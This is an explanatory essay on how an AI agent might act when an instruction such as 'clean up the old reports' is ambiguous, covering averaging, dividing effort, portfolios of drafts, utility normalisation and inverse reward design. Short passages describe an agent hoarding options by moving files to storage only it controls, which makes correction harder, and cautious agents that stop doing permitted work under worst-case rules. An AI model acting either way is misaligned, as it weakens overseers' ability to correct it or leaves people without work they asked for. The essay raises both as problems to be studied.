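The case for committing depends on reasonably accurate credences. In the original shared-folder example, the credence in A could fall from 0.6 to 0.42, with B making up the difference, before tidying became the better choice. Near that point, a small error can reverse the decision, but the loss is small because the two actions are worth almost the same. A large error leads to a larger loss. If people who give this instruction actually want archiving 20% of the time, tidying 70% and deletion 10%, an agent that always archives will average 2.6, while one that always tidies will average 7.

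An agent's credences can also be biased. Armstrong worries that a learning process that favours simple goals will give too little weight to what people really want, because it is complicated. For example, an agent may underrate "archive the old reports except the ones the auditors need" because it is more complicated than "archive the old reports". Armstrong would prefer to correct the probabilities, and considers making the agent more even-handed between goals second best. Dividing effort in proportion to credence would not fix this, because the underrated goal would still get only a small share.

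GX-Chen and colleagues found some evidence that varied behaviour helps when the sources of reward are unreliable. They trained a model on maths problems with a panel of eight judges, of which only six, three or one had the correct answer, and didn't tell the model which. Their method performed better than standard training and two cautious ways of combining the judges' scores. However, on a separate set of competition problems, they counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct, which favours a model that varies its answers. An agent that gets only one attempt at a folder may not get the same benefit.

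Averaging also assumes that utilities are comparable, so that 10 points under one reading are worth as much as 10 under another.

### When the agent expects to learn more

The averaging result applies when the agent has to follow the same plan whichever reading is correct. If the agent will find out partway through what the person meant, it can change course, and this affects what it should do first.

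In a thought experiment from an online forum, an agent has one button that makes a paperclip and another that destroys one. It thinks there is a 51% chance that its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible and a 49% chance that its goal is to have as few as possible. If it can never find out which is right, each press of the first button is worth 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 on average, so it should keep pressing that button, just as an agent certain that it wanted paperclips would.

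Suppose the agent will learn its goal tomorrow. It may do better to wait, or to gain control of the paperclip factory, which would be useful either way. If it makes paperclips in the meantime, it has a reason to make them easy to destroy.

The same reasoning can make archiving better than deletion even when the agent is nearly certain that the person wanted the reports deleted. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.97 to deletion and 0.03 to archiving. If it will never hear from the person again, deleting has an expected utility of 6.7 and archiving 6.12, so it should delete. But suppose the person will check the folder tomorrow and say what they meant. The agent can archive the reports now and delete them later if necessary. If the person wanted deletion, the delay might reduce the utility from 10 to 9, so archiving first has an expected utility of 0.97 × 9 + 0.03 × 10 = 9.03. With only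 a 20% chance of hearing from the person, archiving would be about as good as deleting.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied a general version of this problem, in which a person reveals the true reward function at some unknown time. They compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere within easy reach of many likely customers. If there is a fixed chance p of learning the true reward function at each step, the agent should score each state it could be in as follows:

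score(state) = (1 − p) × average reward + p × average value of the best plan from here

The first term is the average reward from before. The second is higher in states from which the agent could still achieve many different goals, so it discourages irreversible steps. If the agent expects to wait forever for an answer, the best it can do is maximise the average reward.

In this model, the agent has no influence over when it learns the truth. Turner and colleagues warn that in practice, an agent that tries to keep its own options open may prevent people from correcting it, or go where they can't easily reach it. For example, an agent working on the shared folder could prepare for every reading by moving the reports to storage that only it controls, but this would make it harder for the person to undo a mistake.

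## When to divide effort among readings

Committing to one course of action is best as long as each hour of work on it adds as much as the hour before, but in many tasks later hours add less. Suppose someone tells an agent, "Find out how our competitors are doing," and allows it ten hours. The person may want to know about the competitors' finances (credence 0.6), products (0.3) or hiring (0.1). The agent might need only an hour or two to collect the published accounts, and by the tenth hour it could be reading footnotes. It may do more good by spending some of that time on products. How much time to move depends on the *returns to effort*, the utility that each further unit of effort adds.

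### Giving every reading a share

A 2022 forum post proposed that an AI with a vague goal should work out a range of interpretations and fulfil all of them, in proportion to how likely each one is. The proposal concerned a very powerful AI, which might devote 27% of the universe to one interpretation, 19% to another, and so on. The aim was to limit the damage if the AI took its goal too literally, for example by filling the universe with smiley faces when people wanted a world that makes them smile. Even if the AI considered a bad interpretation the most likely, part of the universe would go to better ones.

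The author wanted the shares to depend only on likelihood, because an AI that also considered its chances of success might put all its resources into an easy but bad interpretation. Armstrong describes a similar effect in agents that weigh many possible reward functions. They put their effort into the ones that are easy to satisfy and not too unlikely, which may not include what people really want. Ignoring the chances of success avoids this problem, but the AI then spends resources on interpretations it cannot fulfill.

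One reader replied that researchers usually have an agent maximise its average reward over all the reward functions it considers possible. If each possible reward levels off as the agent puts more effort into it, the agent will still divide its effort without an extra rule about proportions.

Bostrom (2014) had already made a related suggestion in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. If the designers of a superintelligent AI can't settle on one definition of what it should value, they could combine the leading candidates in a single utility function. The argument is strongest for values that are *resource-satiable*, meaning that limited resources can satisfy them almost completely. An AI with astronomical resources could satisfy such values with a small fraction of what it has, so it may matter more that the AI gives them some weight than that it gives other values none.

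Bostrom offers a formula for adding a satiable value to a main one. Without a very small correction term, and as long as the main value isn't negative, it is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

U₁ is the main value, which may grow without limit. U₂ is the satiable value, which runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how much U₂ matters. Suppose γ is 0.1, U₁ is proportional to the resources spent on it, and the AI can satisfy U₂ completely with 1% of its resources. Spending that 1% multiplies the total by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, so the AI will do it. U₂'s share depends on how much it takes to satisfy U₂, whereas the 2022 proposal would set the share by likelihood alone.

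Some values are not satiable. On some moral theories, one more happy mind adds the same amount of value however many there already are. Bostrom sees a case for diversification even then, though a weaker one, because a single physical structure may satisfy two values at once. For example, the value of the world might be proportional to the number of duck-like things in it, while nobody is sure whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Picking one meaning at random would give a 50% chance of a world with no value. An AI that values both might design something that walks and quacks like a duck, and come close to the maximum value whichever meaning is right.

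Giving half the world to silent walkers and half to motionless quackers would be worth no more on average than picking one reading at random. The duck example therefore supports covering both readings with one result more than it supports dividing effort between them. Bostrom thinks it would be better still for the AI to investigate what "duck-like" really means, and to fall back on the mixture if that proves too difficult.

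Dividing resources between separate results is worthwhile only if a small share achieves most of what a reading calls for. Suppose an AI splits its resources 60–30–10 to match its credences in three readings. With constant returns, this does no better on average than picking a reading at random with those chances, which is worse than committing to the most likely one. But suppose a tenth of the resources achieves 90% of what a reading calls for, and each further tenth achieves 90% of what remains. The 60–30–10 split then achieves 99% of the possible benefit on average, while committing achieves only 60%. A nearly even split of about 37–34–29 is better still, and is the best possible, because every reading needs roughly the same amount to be nearly satisfied.

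The proposals also require that the right reading be on the list and that work on one reading not spoil the work on another. Bostrom also warns against including any value that is worse than neutral. If every included value is at least neutral, the worst outcome is some dilution. The 2022 post concedes that a proportional split could break this condition by setting aside part of the universe for something terrible.

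### Ten hours for three readings

The agent investigating the competitors has a much smaller budget, so the exact split matters more. Let u(h) be the utility of spending h hours on the reading that turns out to be right, and suppose that hours on the wrong readings are worth nothing. The agent should choose the hours to maximise

0.6 × u(hours on finances) + 0.3 × u(hours on products) + 0.1 × u(hours on hiring)

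If returns diminish steadily, the agent can find the best split by estimating what the next few minutes would add under each reading, multiplying that by its credence in the reading, and comparing the results. If the result is higher for products than for finances, moving a little time from finances to products raises the total. At the best split, the results are equal for every reading that gets any time.

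| Returns to effort | Finances (0.6) | Products (0.3) | Hiring (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: u(h) = h | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Square-root: u(h) = √h | 7.83 | 1.96 | 0.22 |
| Logarithmic: u(h) = log h | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Nothing below 4 hours, full value from 4 hours | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Nothing below 6 hours, full value from 6 hours | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With logarithmic returns, dividing effort in proportion to credence is exactly right. The value of the next moment of work on a reading is proportional to 1/h, where h is the hours already spent on it, so the agent should make credence divided by hours the same for every reading. Here 0.6/6, 0.3/3 and 0.1/1 are all 0.1. With square-root returns, the value of the next moment is proportional to 1/√h, so the hours should be in proportion to the square of the credence, or 0.36 to 0.09 to 0.01. Finances, which is twice as likely as products, then gets four times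 as many hours.

The logarithmic case is worth taking seriously because, as Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour*, the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Suppose the agent thinks a figure in the competitors' accounts is as likely to take one to two hours to find as two to four, or four to eight. Each doubling of its time then adds the same chance of finding the figure.

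The plain logarithm falls without limit near zero, so an agent that took it literally would consider it infinitely bad to leave out any reading, however unlikely. More realistically, the first hour is worth as much as the next two together, and those two are worth as much as the next four. The value of h hours is then log₂(1 + h), and the best split becomes 6.8, 2.9 and 0.3 hours. The agent can now leave out any reading whose credence is low enough.

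Even slowly diminishing returns can make it best for the agent to divide its time. Armstrong revisits the robot that does best to stay on the slightly likelier of two squares. If each further turn on a square is worth even a little less than the one before, the robot's best policy is to keep coming back to both. Armstrong thinks this explains much of the unease about agents that pursue a single goal. A world with both friendship and fun is better than one with twice as much friendship and no fun, but a reward function with constant returns may give them the same reward.

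Some work is useless until it reaches a certain point. Suppose the person can't use a report on finances, products or hiring that took less than four hours. The agent should then spend four hours on finances and four on products, which gives it a 90% chance of serving the right reading and leaves two hours for checking. A proportional split of six, three and one hours would waste the time on products and hiring, leaving only the 60% chance from finances. If each report takes at least six hours, the agent can complete only one and should choose finances. If each takes at least seven, the proportional split would produce no usable report.

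The agent may not know what the returns look like. The next table shows how well four plans do under different assumptions about them, as a percentage of the best possible result under each assumption.

| Hours on finances, products, hiring | Constant | Square-root | log₂(1 + h) | Needs 4 hours | Needs 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 100% | 88% | 86% | 67% | 100% |
| 7.83, 1.96, 0.22 | 88% | 100% | 99% | 67% | 100% |
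| 6, 3, 1 | 77% | 97% | 99% | 67% | 100% |
| 5, 5, 0 | 75% | 94% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

If returns diminish smoothly, the proportional split is a good rule of thumb. It comes within 3% of the best result in both columns. Larger losses come from dividing effort when returns are constant and from misjudging how much work a useful result takes. An agent that is unsure about either should find out how much detail the person needs before choosing between six and seven hours on finances.

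Averaging over several possible curves doesn't fully solve the problem. One reader pointed out to Armstrong that the curves that flatten most slowly would probably dominate the average, because they reach the highest values. Armstrong suggested putting the curves on a common scale before averaging them. The agent can also learn about returns as it works. If the second hour on finances turns up almost nothing new, the agent has a reason to move on to products earlier than planned.

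In practice, the agent can plan one hour at a time without solving equations, giving each hour to the reading where credence multiplied by the expected gain is highest. With square-root returns, the first hour on finances is worth 0.6 and the second only 0.25. The first hour on products is worth 0.3, so the agent plans that before a second hour on finances. Repeating this gives eight hours to finances, two to products and none to hiring. The method works when returns diminish steadily, but it can fail when work yields nothing until it reaches a threshold, because no single hour appears to achieve anything.

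### Thousands of readings

The same method works for a much longer list of readings. Suppose the agent assigns a credence of 0.5 to finances, 0.25 to products and 0.05 to hiring, and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among a thousand others, such as the competitors' legal disputes or office leases. A proportional split would spend two of the ten hours on these thousand readings, or about seven seconds each, which is too little time to learn much about any of them.

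Under other assumptions about returns, the rare readings get almost nothing. With square-root returns, all thousand together get less than five seconds. With log₂(1 + h), the agent should spend seven hours on finances and three on products, and none on anything else. Even the first minutes on hiring would be worth less than the last minutes on products. So even when the list of unlikely readings is long, the agent can ignore most of them once it takes into account that work has to get started before it achieves anything.

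A proportional split looks more attractive for a superintelligent AI than for an office agent because the superintelligent AI has far more to divide. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI controls 100 billion galaxies. A reading with a credence of one in a thousand would get 100 million of them, which may be more than enough. An office agent dividing ten hours of work the same way would give that reading only 36 seconds.

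When no reading stands out, dividing effort doesn't help much. If there are a thousand equally likely readings and the agent has time to serve two, its chance of success is 0.2%. Merging readings that call for the same work may help. For example, readings about revenue, profit and debt could all lead the agent to the same published accounts. If the readings are still separate after that, the agent needs either a result that serves many of them or an answer from the person about what they meant.

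### Splitting when values can't be compared

Philanthropists also divide large sums among causes, and a discussion on another online forum distinguished two reasons for doing so. One is diminishing returns. A foundation may give to the cause that does the most good per dollar until further gifts would do more good elsewhere. This requires comparing the causes on one scale, and it makes sense even if the foundation is certain how much good each gift would do. The other reason applies when the causes rest on moral views that have no common scale. The foundation then can't say which gift does more good, so it gives each view a share.

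The participant who drew this distinction illustrated diminishing returns with two curves of total benefit, and suggested funding the initially better cause until the curves cross. Another participant pointed out that the time to switch is when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. In the competitor example with square-root returns, any number of hours on finances has a higher expected utility than the same number on products, so the curves never cross, but the agent should still give products nearly two hours.

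The same discussion included a dispute about a supposed theorem. Someone had suggested that if projects have logarithmic returns, and most of the impact is likely to come from whichever project turns out best, then one should divide resources roughly in proportion to each project's chance of being the best. The idea is appealing because logarithmic returns do give an 80–20 split between two strategies with an 80% and a 20% chance of being the right one.

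A critic replied that the theorem is false as stated, because only the expected value of each project matters. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of success, and a second, independent project has a 1% chance but would be worth ten times as much. The projects have the same expected value at every level of funding, so the best split is even. But the first project is about ten times as likely to be the best, so under the theorem it would get roughly 91% of the money.

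The objection doesn't affect the split of 6, 3 and 1 hours, which applies when exactly one reading is right and a good answer would be worth the same whichever it is. Otherwise, the agent should multiply each credence by the value of a good answer under that reading. For example, if a good answer about hiring would be worth three times as much as one about finances or products, the weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. With logarithmic returns, the best split is 5, 2.5 and 2.5 hours.

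The same participant found proportional shares a bit "fishy" for values that can't be compared. Someone who calls two causes incomparable and then divides money by how likely each is to be the best seems to be comparing them. But in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who is about to give away her fortune and is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that Jane should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. Lloyd builds a similar idea into a general method in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Under this method, a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities would let that theory control 60% of the donations.

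Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe two problems with the rule. It can't be applied to a choice between pushing a man in front of a trolley and leaving him alone, because neither can be done in part. It can also recommend an act that is wrong according to every theory. In one of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. Blocking either shaft completely saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Dividing the bricks between the shafts, as the rule recommends, washes debris into both and kills all the animals.

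An agent can make the same mistake with ordinary files. If someone asks it to "fix the dates" in a spreadsheet, they may want the day first or the month first. Converting half the rows to each format would make the spreadsheet worse under both readings. Dividing effort makes sense for research into finances and products because the agent can deliver both reports.

Divided efforts can also cancel out. Suppose Jane is torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is bad. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, she achieves nothing according to either theory. Funding bed nets against malaria would be better on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore think she should fund the bed nets, and they replace simple proportional shares with imagined bargaining between representatives of the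 theories.

These problems give an agent a reason to compare whole outcomes before dividing its effort, but they don't show that it should bargain. As Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, people who are unsure about ordinary facts can often measure the results on a shared scale, such as dollars won or lost at a casino. Uncertainty about what one person meant is usually more like this factual uncertainty than like a conflict between moral theories, because all the readings concern what would be useful to the same person. In the competitor example, the reason to divide the ten hours is diminishing returns.

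### Several drafts, one of which has to be right

Another way to divide effort is to write several drafts and let the person keep the best one. An agent with time for two drafts should write one for each of the two most likely readings, as with the shared folder. Here those readings are finances and products.

The training method that GX-Chen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and New York University, published in June 2026 has the name ROSA, short for "Randomized Objectives, Set Actions". As a formula, its score for a set of n independent outputs is

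score = average over reward functions R of the expected value of max(R(output 1), …, R(output n))

The order of the operations matters. If the training process averaged the reward functions first, the model could get the highest score by giving the same output every time. Taking the maximum under each reward function before averaging makes a second, different output valuable, because it may succeed where the first one fails.

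To see what the best model would do, suppose each reading has exactly one right draft, which scores 1, and that every other draft scores 0. If the model writes a draft for reading i with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n drafts fits that reading is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The model should therefore maximise

Σ credenceᵢ × (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ)

With two drafts, a small increase in pᵢ raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to credenceᵢ × (1 − pᵢ). For finances and products, the best probabilities satisfy 0.6 × (1 − p₁) = 0.3 × (1 − p₂) and add up to 1, which gives 2/3 and 1/3, the same mix as for the shared folder. Both sides then equal 0.2. For hiring, the same product is only 0.1 even when its probability is zero, so its probability should stay at zero. With these probabilities the model succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 67.6% if it draws readings with probabilities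 equal to its credences.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove the general result for two or more drafts. The model should write for the k likeliest readings, with probabilities

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) × wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₖ), where wᵢ = credenceᵢ^(−1/(n − 1))

Here k is the largest number of readings that can be included while the least likely of them still has a positive probability. The table applies the formula to the competitor example. A single draft should follow the most likely reading.

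| Drafts | Chance that each draft is about finances, products, hiring | Success with independent drafts | Success with planned drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 67%, 33%, 0% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 59%, 41%, 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 51%, 38%, 11% | 86% | 100% |
| 10 | 39%, 35%, 26% | 99% | 100% |

As the number of drafts grows, the probabilities become more even. Extra drafts about finances increasingly repeat one another, so drafts for the unlikely readings become more worthwhile. No row's probabilities match the credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best mix, like the best split of the ten hours, depends on how quickly repeated effort stops being useful.

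The last column shows the disadvantage of writing drafts independently. An agent that plans its drafts together needs only three to cover all three readings, while ten independent drafts still miss the right one about 1% of the time. In a related method by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, a model writes several answers in sequence within one response, so that later answers can take account of earlier ones. GX-Chen and colleagues note some drawbacks of this method, such as longer outputs and the need for a model that reliably keeps to a fixed format. Whether writing in sequence gives better results with current language models is still disputed.

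In the experiment with odd and even numbers, where standard training taught the model nothing, GX-Chen and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for variety, but the model remained no better than an untrained one.

A more practical test used mathematics problems and four reward functions. Each rewarded only correct answers within a different length range, to represent readers who want anything from a brief solution to a detailed explanation. The model with standard training mostly wrote answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The ROSA model wrote answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate overall. This resembles the situation of an agent that doesn't know how much detail a person wants, although the researchers chose the four preferences themselves.

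Other researchers encourage variety by rewarding it directly, and GX-Chen and colleagues show how this can go wrong. With an added reward for randomness, the best policy gives every possible output some chance, including very bad ones. Multiplying the reward by a measure of variety can rank a policy that is right half the time above one that is right nearly every time. In the competitor example, a bonus for variety might encourage a draft about the colour of the competitors' logos. Under ROSA, a different draft adds value only if it scores well under some reading. But ROSA needs more information, because someone has to supply the possible reward functions and their probabilities.

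The experiment with eight unreliable judges suggests that the list doesn't have to be very accurate. ROSA outperformed two cautious methods there. One used the lowest score from any judge, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average score. Using the lowest score is a poor way to handle conflicting readings because it would give every specialised draft a zero. For example, a draft about finances is useless to someone who wanted to know about hiring.

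### Choosing a portfolio of results

If the agent can plan its drafts together, it has to pick a good set. *Data-Driven Solution Portfolios* (Lattanzi, Maggiori and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose k solutions in advance to maximize the expected value of the best one. One example is a commuter who works out a few routes beforehand and takes whichever suits the day's traffic. Another is a betting pool in which each person can submit several predictions for a basketball tournament and needs only one to win.

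A simple way to build the set is with a greedy algorithm, which adds one solution at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the expected value of the best solution in the set. For the three drafts about competitors, it picks finances, then products, then hiring, which is the best order.

The greedy algorithm can go wrong when drafts overlap. Suppose there are four readings: finances (30%), hiring (30%), products (20%) and marketing (20%). The agent has time for two drafts and can choose from three, which cover finances and hiring, finances and products, or hiring and marketing. The algorithm starts with finances and hiring, because that draft has the highest chance of success at 60%. Either of the others then adds only 20 points, for a total of 80%. Writing the other two drafts would have covered all four readings.

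Lattanzi and colleagues explain that the greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, because each new solution adds less as the set grows. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for the problem in general unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

The greedy algorithm has to compare all the solutions at every step. This is easy with three drafts, but the number of possible solutions often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the agent could look up any of 50 facts and each draft has room for ten, there are about ten billion possible drafts.

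Lattanzi and colleagues give a faster algorithm for one family of such problems. In the simplest version, each solution is a choice of r items from a list, and each item is independently worth 1 with a known probability and 0 otherwise. The algorithm also handles more complicated rules about which items can go together, as long as the rules have a structure called a matroid. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of items, and it always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value.

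A good portfolio may include solutions with lower average scores if they sometimes do much better than expected, and do so in different circumstances. If every solution reliably scores about the same, having several adds almost nothing. A draft on hiring has only a 10% chance of success, so it is a poor choice on its own, but it is the ideal third draft because it succeeds exactly when the other two fail.

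The fast algorithm assumes that each fact's usefulness is independent of the others', which limits how far it applies to instructions, because the usefulness of every fact depends on the same underlying reading. If the person wanted to know about finances, revenue, profit and debt are all likely to be useful, but if they wanted to know about hiring, none of them may be. An agent with a short list of readings can instead plan one good draft for each, along with a few that combine readings, and run the greedy algorithm on those drafts.

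The agent also has to consider the effort it takes the person to read the drafts. The second draft about competitors raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points and the third by 10. If reading each extra draft takes away 15% of the value of a right answer, the agent should write only two.

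## Comparing stakes across readings and guarding against harmful ones

An agent adds up utilities from different readings whether it commits to one action or divides its effort, so the readings need a common scale. Suppose the agent multiplies every score in the tidying column of the shared-folder table by three. Someone who wanted tidying would still rank the three actions in the same order and accept the same gambles between them, so their preferences haven't changed. But tidying now has an expected utility of 0.3 × 30 = 9, compared with 6.6 for archiving, so the agent switches to tidying the reports, as it would with any multiplier above 2.2.

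Utility theory derives a person's utilities from their choices among gambles, and those choices don't settle the units. The choice of units doesn't matter when the agent knows what the person wants. Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, warned that it does matter when an agent averages over several possible utility functions, because the decision then depends on how the agent represents each one.

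Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, show that a reading's scale and its credence do the same job in such an average. They stretch or shrink each reading's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then combine the credence and the original scale in a single number:

loudness(reading) = credence × (best score − worst score), divided by the total for all readings

In the shared-folder table, the scores run from −100 to 10 if the person wanted archiving or tidying, and from 0 to 10 if they wanted deletion. Multiplying each reading's credence by its range of scores gives 66, 33 and 1, so the three readings have a loudness of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. The deletion reading has a credence of 0.1 but only a hundredth of the influence. Tripling the tidying scores raises the second product from 33 to 99, just as tripling the credence would, so nobody could tell from the agent's choices alone whether it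 considered tidying more likely or more important.

Even with two equally likely readings, the choice of unit can greatly change how an agent compares outcomes. Suppose losing a report is as bad as leaving it untidy under one reading, and a million times as bad under the other. If the agent counts an untidy report as 1 under both readings, a lost report averages about 500,000, so losing it seems about 500,000 times as bad. If the agent instead counts a lost report as 1 under both, an untidy one averages about 0.5, so losing it seems only about twice as bad.

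An unlikely reading can also determine the decision if its scores are very large. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) illustrates this with moral theories. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Suppose someone who is 99% confident in the average view and 1% confident in the total view can create either one person with a well-being of 10 or a thousand people with a well-being of 1 each. The options score 10 and 1 on the average view, and 10 and 1,000 on the total view. Weighted by confidence, the scores are 10 for the one person and 10.99 for the thousand, so a theory this person almost entirely rejects determines the choice. Armstrong then adds a theory that multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than 3,000 digits, so this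 theory determines the choice unless its credence is extraordinarily small.

### Putting the readings on one scale

Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill compared five ways to *normalise* the theories, which means rescaling each one's utilities before adding them up. The table applies these methods to the shared folder, with archiving, tidying and deleting as the only options. The last column assumes the person wanted either archiving or deletion, and shows how confident the agent would have to be that they wanted deletion before it deleted the reports.

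| Method | What it makes equal for every reading | Credence needed to delete |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing (scores as given) | 96% |
| Min-max | Gap between the best and worst actions | 71% |
| Mean-max | Gap between the best action and the average | 76% |
| Min-mean | Gap between the average and the worst action | 68% |
| Variance | Variance of the scores | 69% |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two actions | 71% |

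Under the original scores, an agent should delete the reports only if it is nearly certain the person wants that. A mistaken deletion scores 110 points lower than archiving would have, while mistakenly archiving them scores only 4 points lower than deletion would have. All five methods weaken this protection by scaling up the small stakes of the deletion reading until they match the large stakes of the archiving reading.

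Each method also has its own problems. Min-max depends on the worst thing the agent could do, even if it would never do it, and Armstrong suspects this leaves the method open to extortion. One reader objected that min-max gives overwhelming weight to theories on which nothing very bad can happen, such as the deletion reading, whose worst outcome is a cluttered folder. Yet min-max did best in the formal comparison. For example, it was the only one of the five methods that gives the same result when the agent lists an action twice.

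Armstrong finds mean-max most appealing, because an agent's job is to move the world from a random outcome to the best one. But the average depends on how the agent lists its options. If it lists "delete the files" and "empty the folder" as separate actions, although they have the same effect, the credence needed to delete falls from 76% to 63%. Min-mean has the same weakness, and Armstrong sees little meaning in the gap between random behaviour and disaster. The weights from the variance and mean-difference methods can change when the agent learns something irrelevant before acting, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

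A later proposal instead measures each reading's gains from the average result of picking a reading at random, according to the credences, and doing what it calls for. Listing an action twice then makes no difference. However, a likely reading's average result under random choice is already close to its best, and the rescaling magnifies this small gap, so the reading's credence counts twice. If the person wanted either archiving or deletion, this method deletes the reports as soon as deletion is more than 50% likely, however bad a mistake would be.

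### What the person would trade

An agent following an everyday instruction can often avoid these methods, because it can use the person's own trade-offs to compare the stakes of different readings. All the readings of "clean up" concern the same person, whose time is worth about the same whatever they meant.

Suppose 10 points stand for an hour of that time. Archiving scores 10 if it saves the person an hour of doing it themselves. Deleting reports they wanted to keep scores −100 if they would need ten hours to reconstruct them. If they wanted the reports deleted and the agent archives them instead, they spend 24 minutes checking and emptying the archive, which lowers the score from 10 to 6. To triple the tidying scores, the agent would now need evidence that tidying saves three hours. A score of a billion for some far-fetched reading would stand for 100 million hours, so the agent should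 be suspicious of it.

One reader of Armstrong's post suggested similarly giving a dollar the same value under each moral theory. This works badly for a theory on which money hardly matters, although using a broader basket of resources would help. The reader then noticed a worse problem with theories that have diminishing returns. Spending less on such a theory makes each further dollar more valuable, so the rescaling lowers the theory's weight. It then gets even less money, and eventually none. The reader still thought the approach made sense for an AI that is learning what a person values. An agent can avoid this feedback loop by setting the exchange rate once, before it decides how to divide its effort.

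Fallenstein and Stiennon are more doubtful. They see no basis for calling someone's preferences under one hypothesis "twice as strong" as under another if an agent infers those preferences purely from the person's choices. But different readings of an office instruction still describe the same person, who has the same salary, deadlines and dislike of lost work whether they meant "archive" or "tidy". The agent can measure the readings against these. The method is less reliable when the harm falls on others. The user's hours don't measure the harm a lost medical file would do to a patient, for example, so the agent has to count that harm separately.

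### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A common scale doesn't help if the scores are wrong for situations the person never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by having a robot treat the goal it receives as evidence about the true goal. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function with dirt paths and grass in mind, and it works well in her tests. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't cover, and if it takes the function literally, it may drive straight through.

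The method first models how Alice chose her reward function. It assumes that she was more likely to write one that produces good behaviour in the tests, as judged by her true goal:

chance of stated goal, given true goal ∝ exp(β × true reward that the stated goal earns in the tests)

The number β represents how good Alice is at writing reward functions. If β is 1, she is about 150 times as likely to write a particular function as one that earns 5 points less.

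The robot then applies Bayes' rule to find how likely each possible true goal is, much as the listener who hears "blue" considers what else the speaker could have said. The robot learns a lot about grass from Alice's choice, but it learns nothing about lava. There was no lava in the tests, so a goal that penalises lava fits her choice exactly as well as one that ignores it.

Finally, the robot draws a sample of possible goals and chooses a route that does well even under the least favourable one. Averaging over the goals might not be enough. If lava were equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its average value would be 0, and a robot using the average would cross it whenever that was the shortest way. A robot that plans for the worst case treats lava as worth −10 and goes around it.

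Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Lavaland*, a grid of squares with no lava in training and about 5% lava afterwards. In one version, the robot could recognise lava but had no information about its value. In another, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In both, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. It also avoided lava in a harder version, where the robot had only 50 measurements for each square and no category for lava. But when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was likely to label some of the lava "target". The cautious robot had to make its inference from the labels instead of the raw measurements, which was harder.

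These were small worlds with simple reward functions, but the idea also applies to instructions. Someone who says "clean up the old reports" is probably thinking only of reports. The instruction is therefore little evidence about what should happen to a signed contract in the same folder, and the agent should leave the contract where it is.

Alice's robot cannot learn from the method what lava is worth. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) later proposed having the robot ask. Its example is an assistant that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In the tests, the assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, so she never notices that she forgot to mention overnight flights. The improved assistant asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and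 one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but when she chooses the second, the assistant learns that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight.

Mindermann and colleagues had simulated users choose from small sets of reward functions. After as few as five of these questions, their version led to better decisions in new situations than the original method did. It still can't learn the value of something absent from the training environment, so it would not have solved the lava problem.

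Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, dealt with this by continuing to ask questions as the robot met new environments and planning cautiously in the meantime. The earlier questioning method came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the goal. The new method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, or about 40 when new features kept appearing. These answers also came from a simulated user who knew the true goal, which makes the task easier than with a real person.

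### When caution stops all work

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. For example, it would go around a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. Liampas observed robots staying close to their starting point while they were unsure of the goal, and calls the general problem "blindness to success".

The shared folder shows how easily this happens. Suppose that leaving the folder alone scores 0 under every reading. Archiving, tidying and doing nothing then all have a worst score of 0, so a rule based only on the worst case gives the agent no reason to choose work over doing nothing. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that moving the reports would break links that colleagues would need two hours to repair, for a score of −20. Archiving still has an expected utility of about 6.3, but the worst-case rule now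 forbids it.

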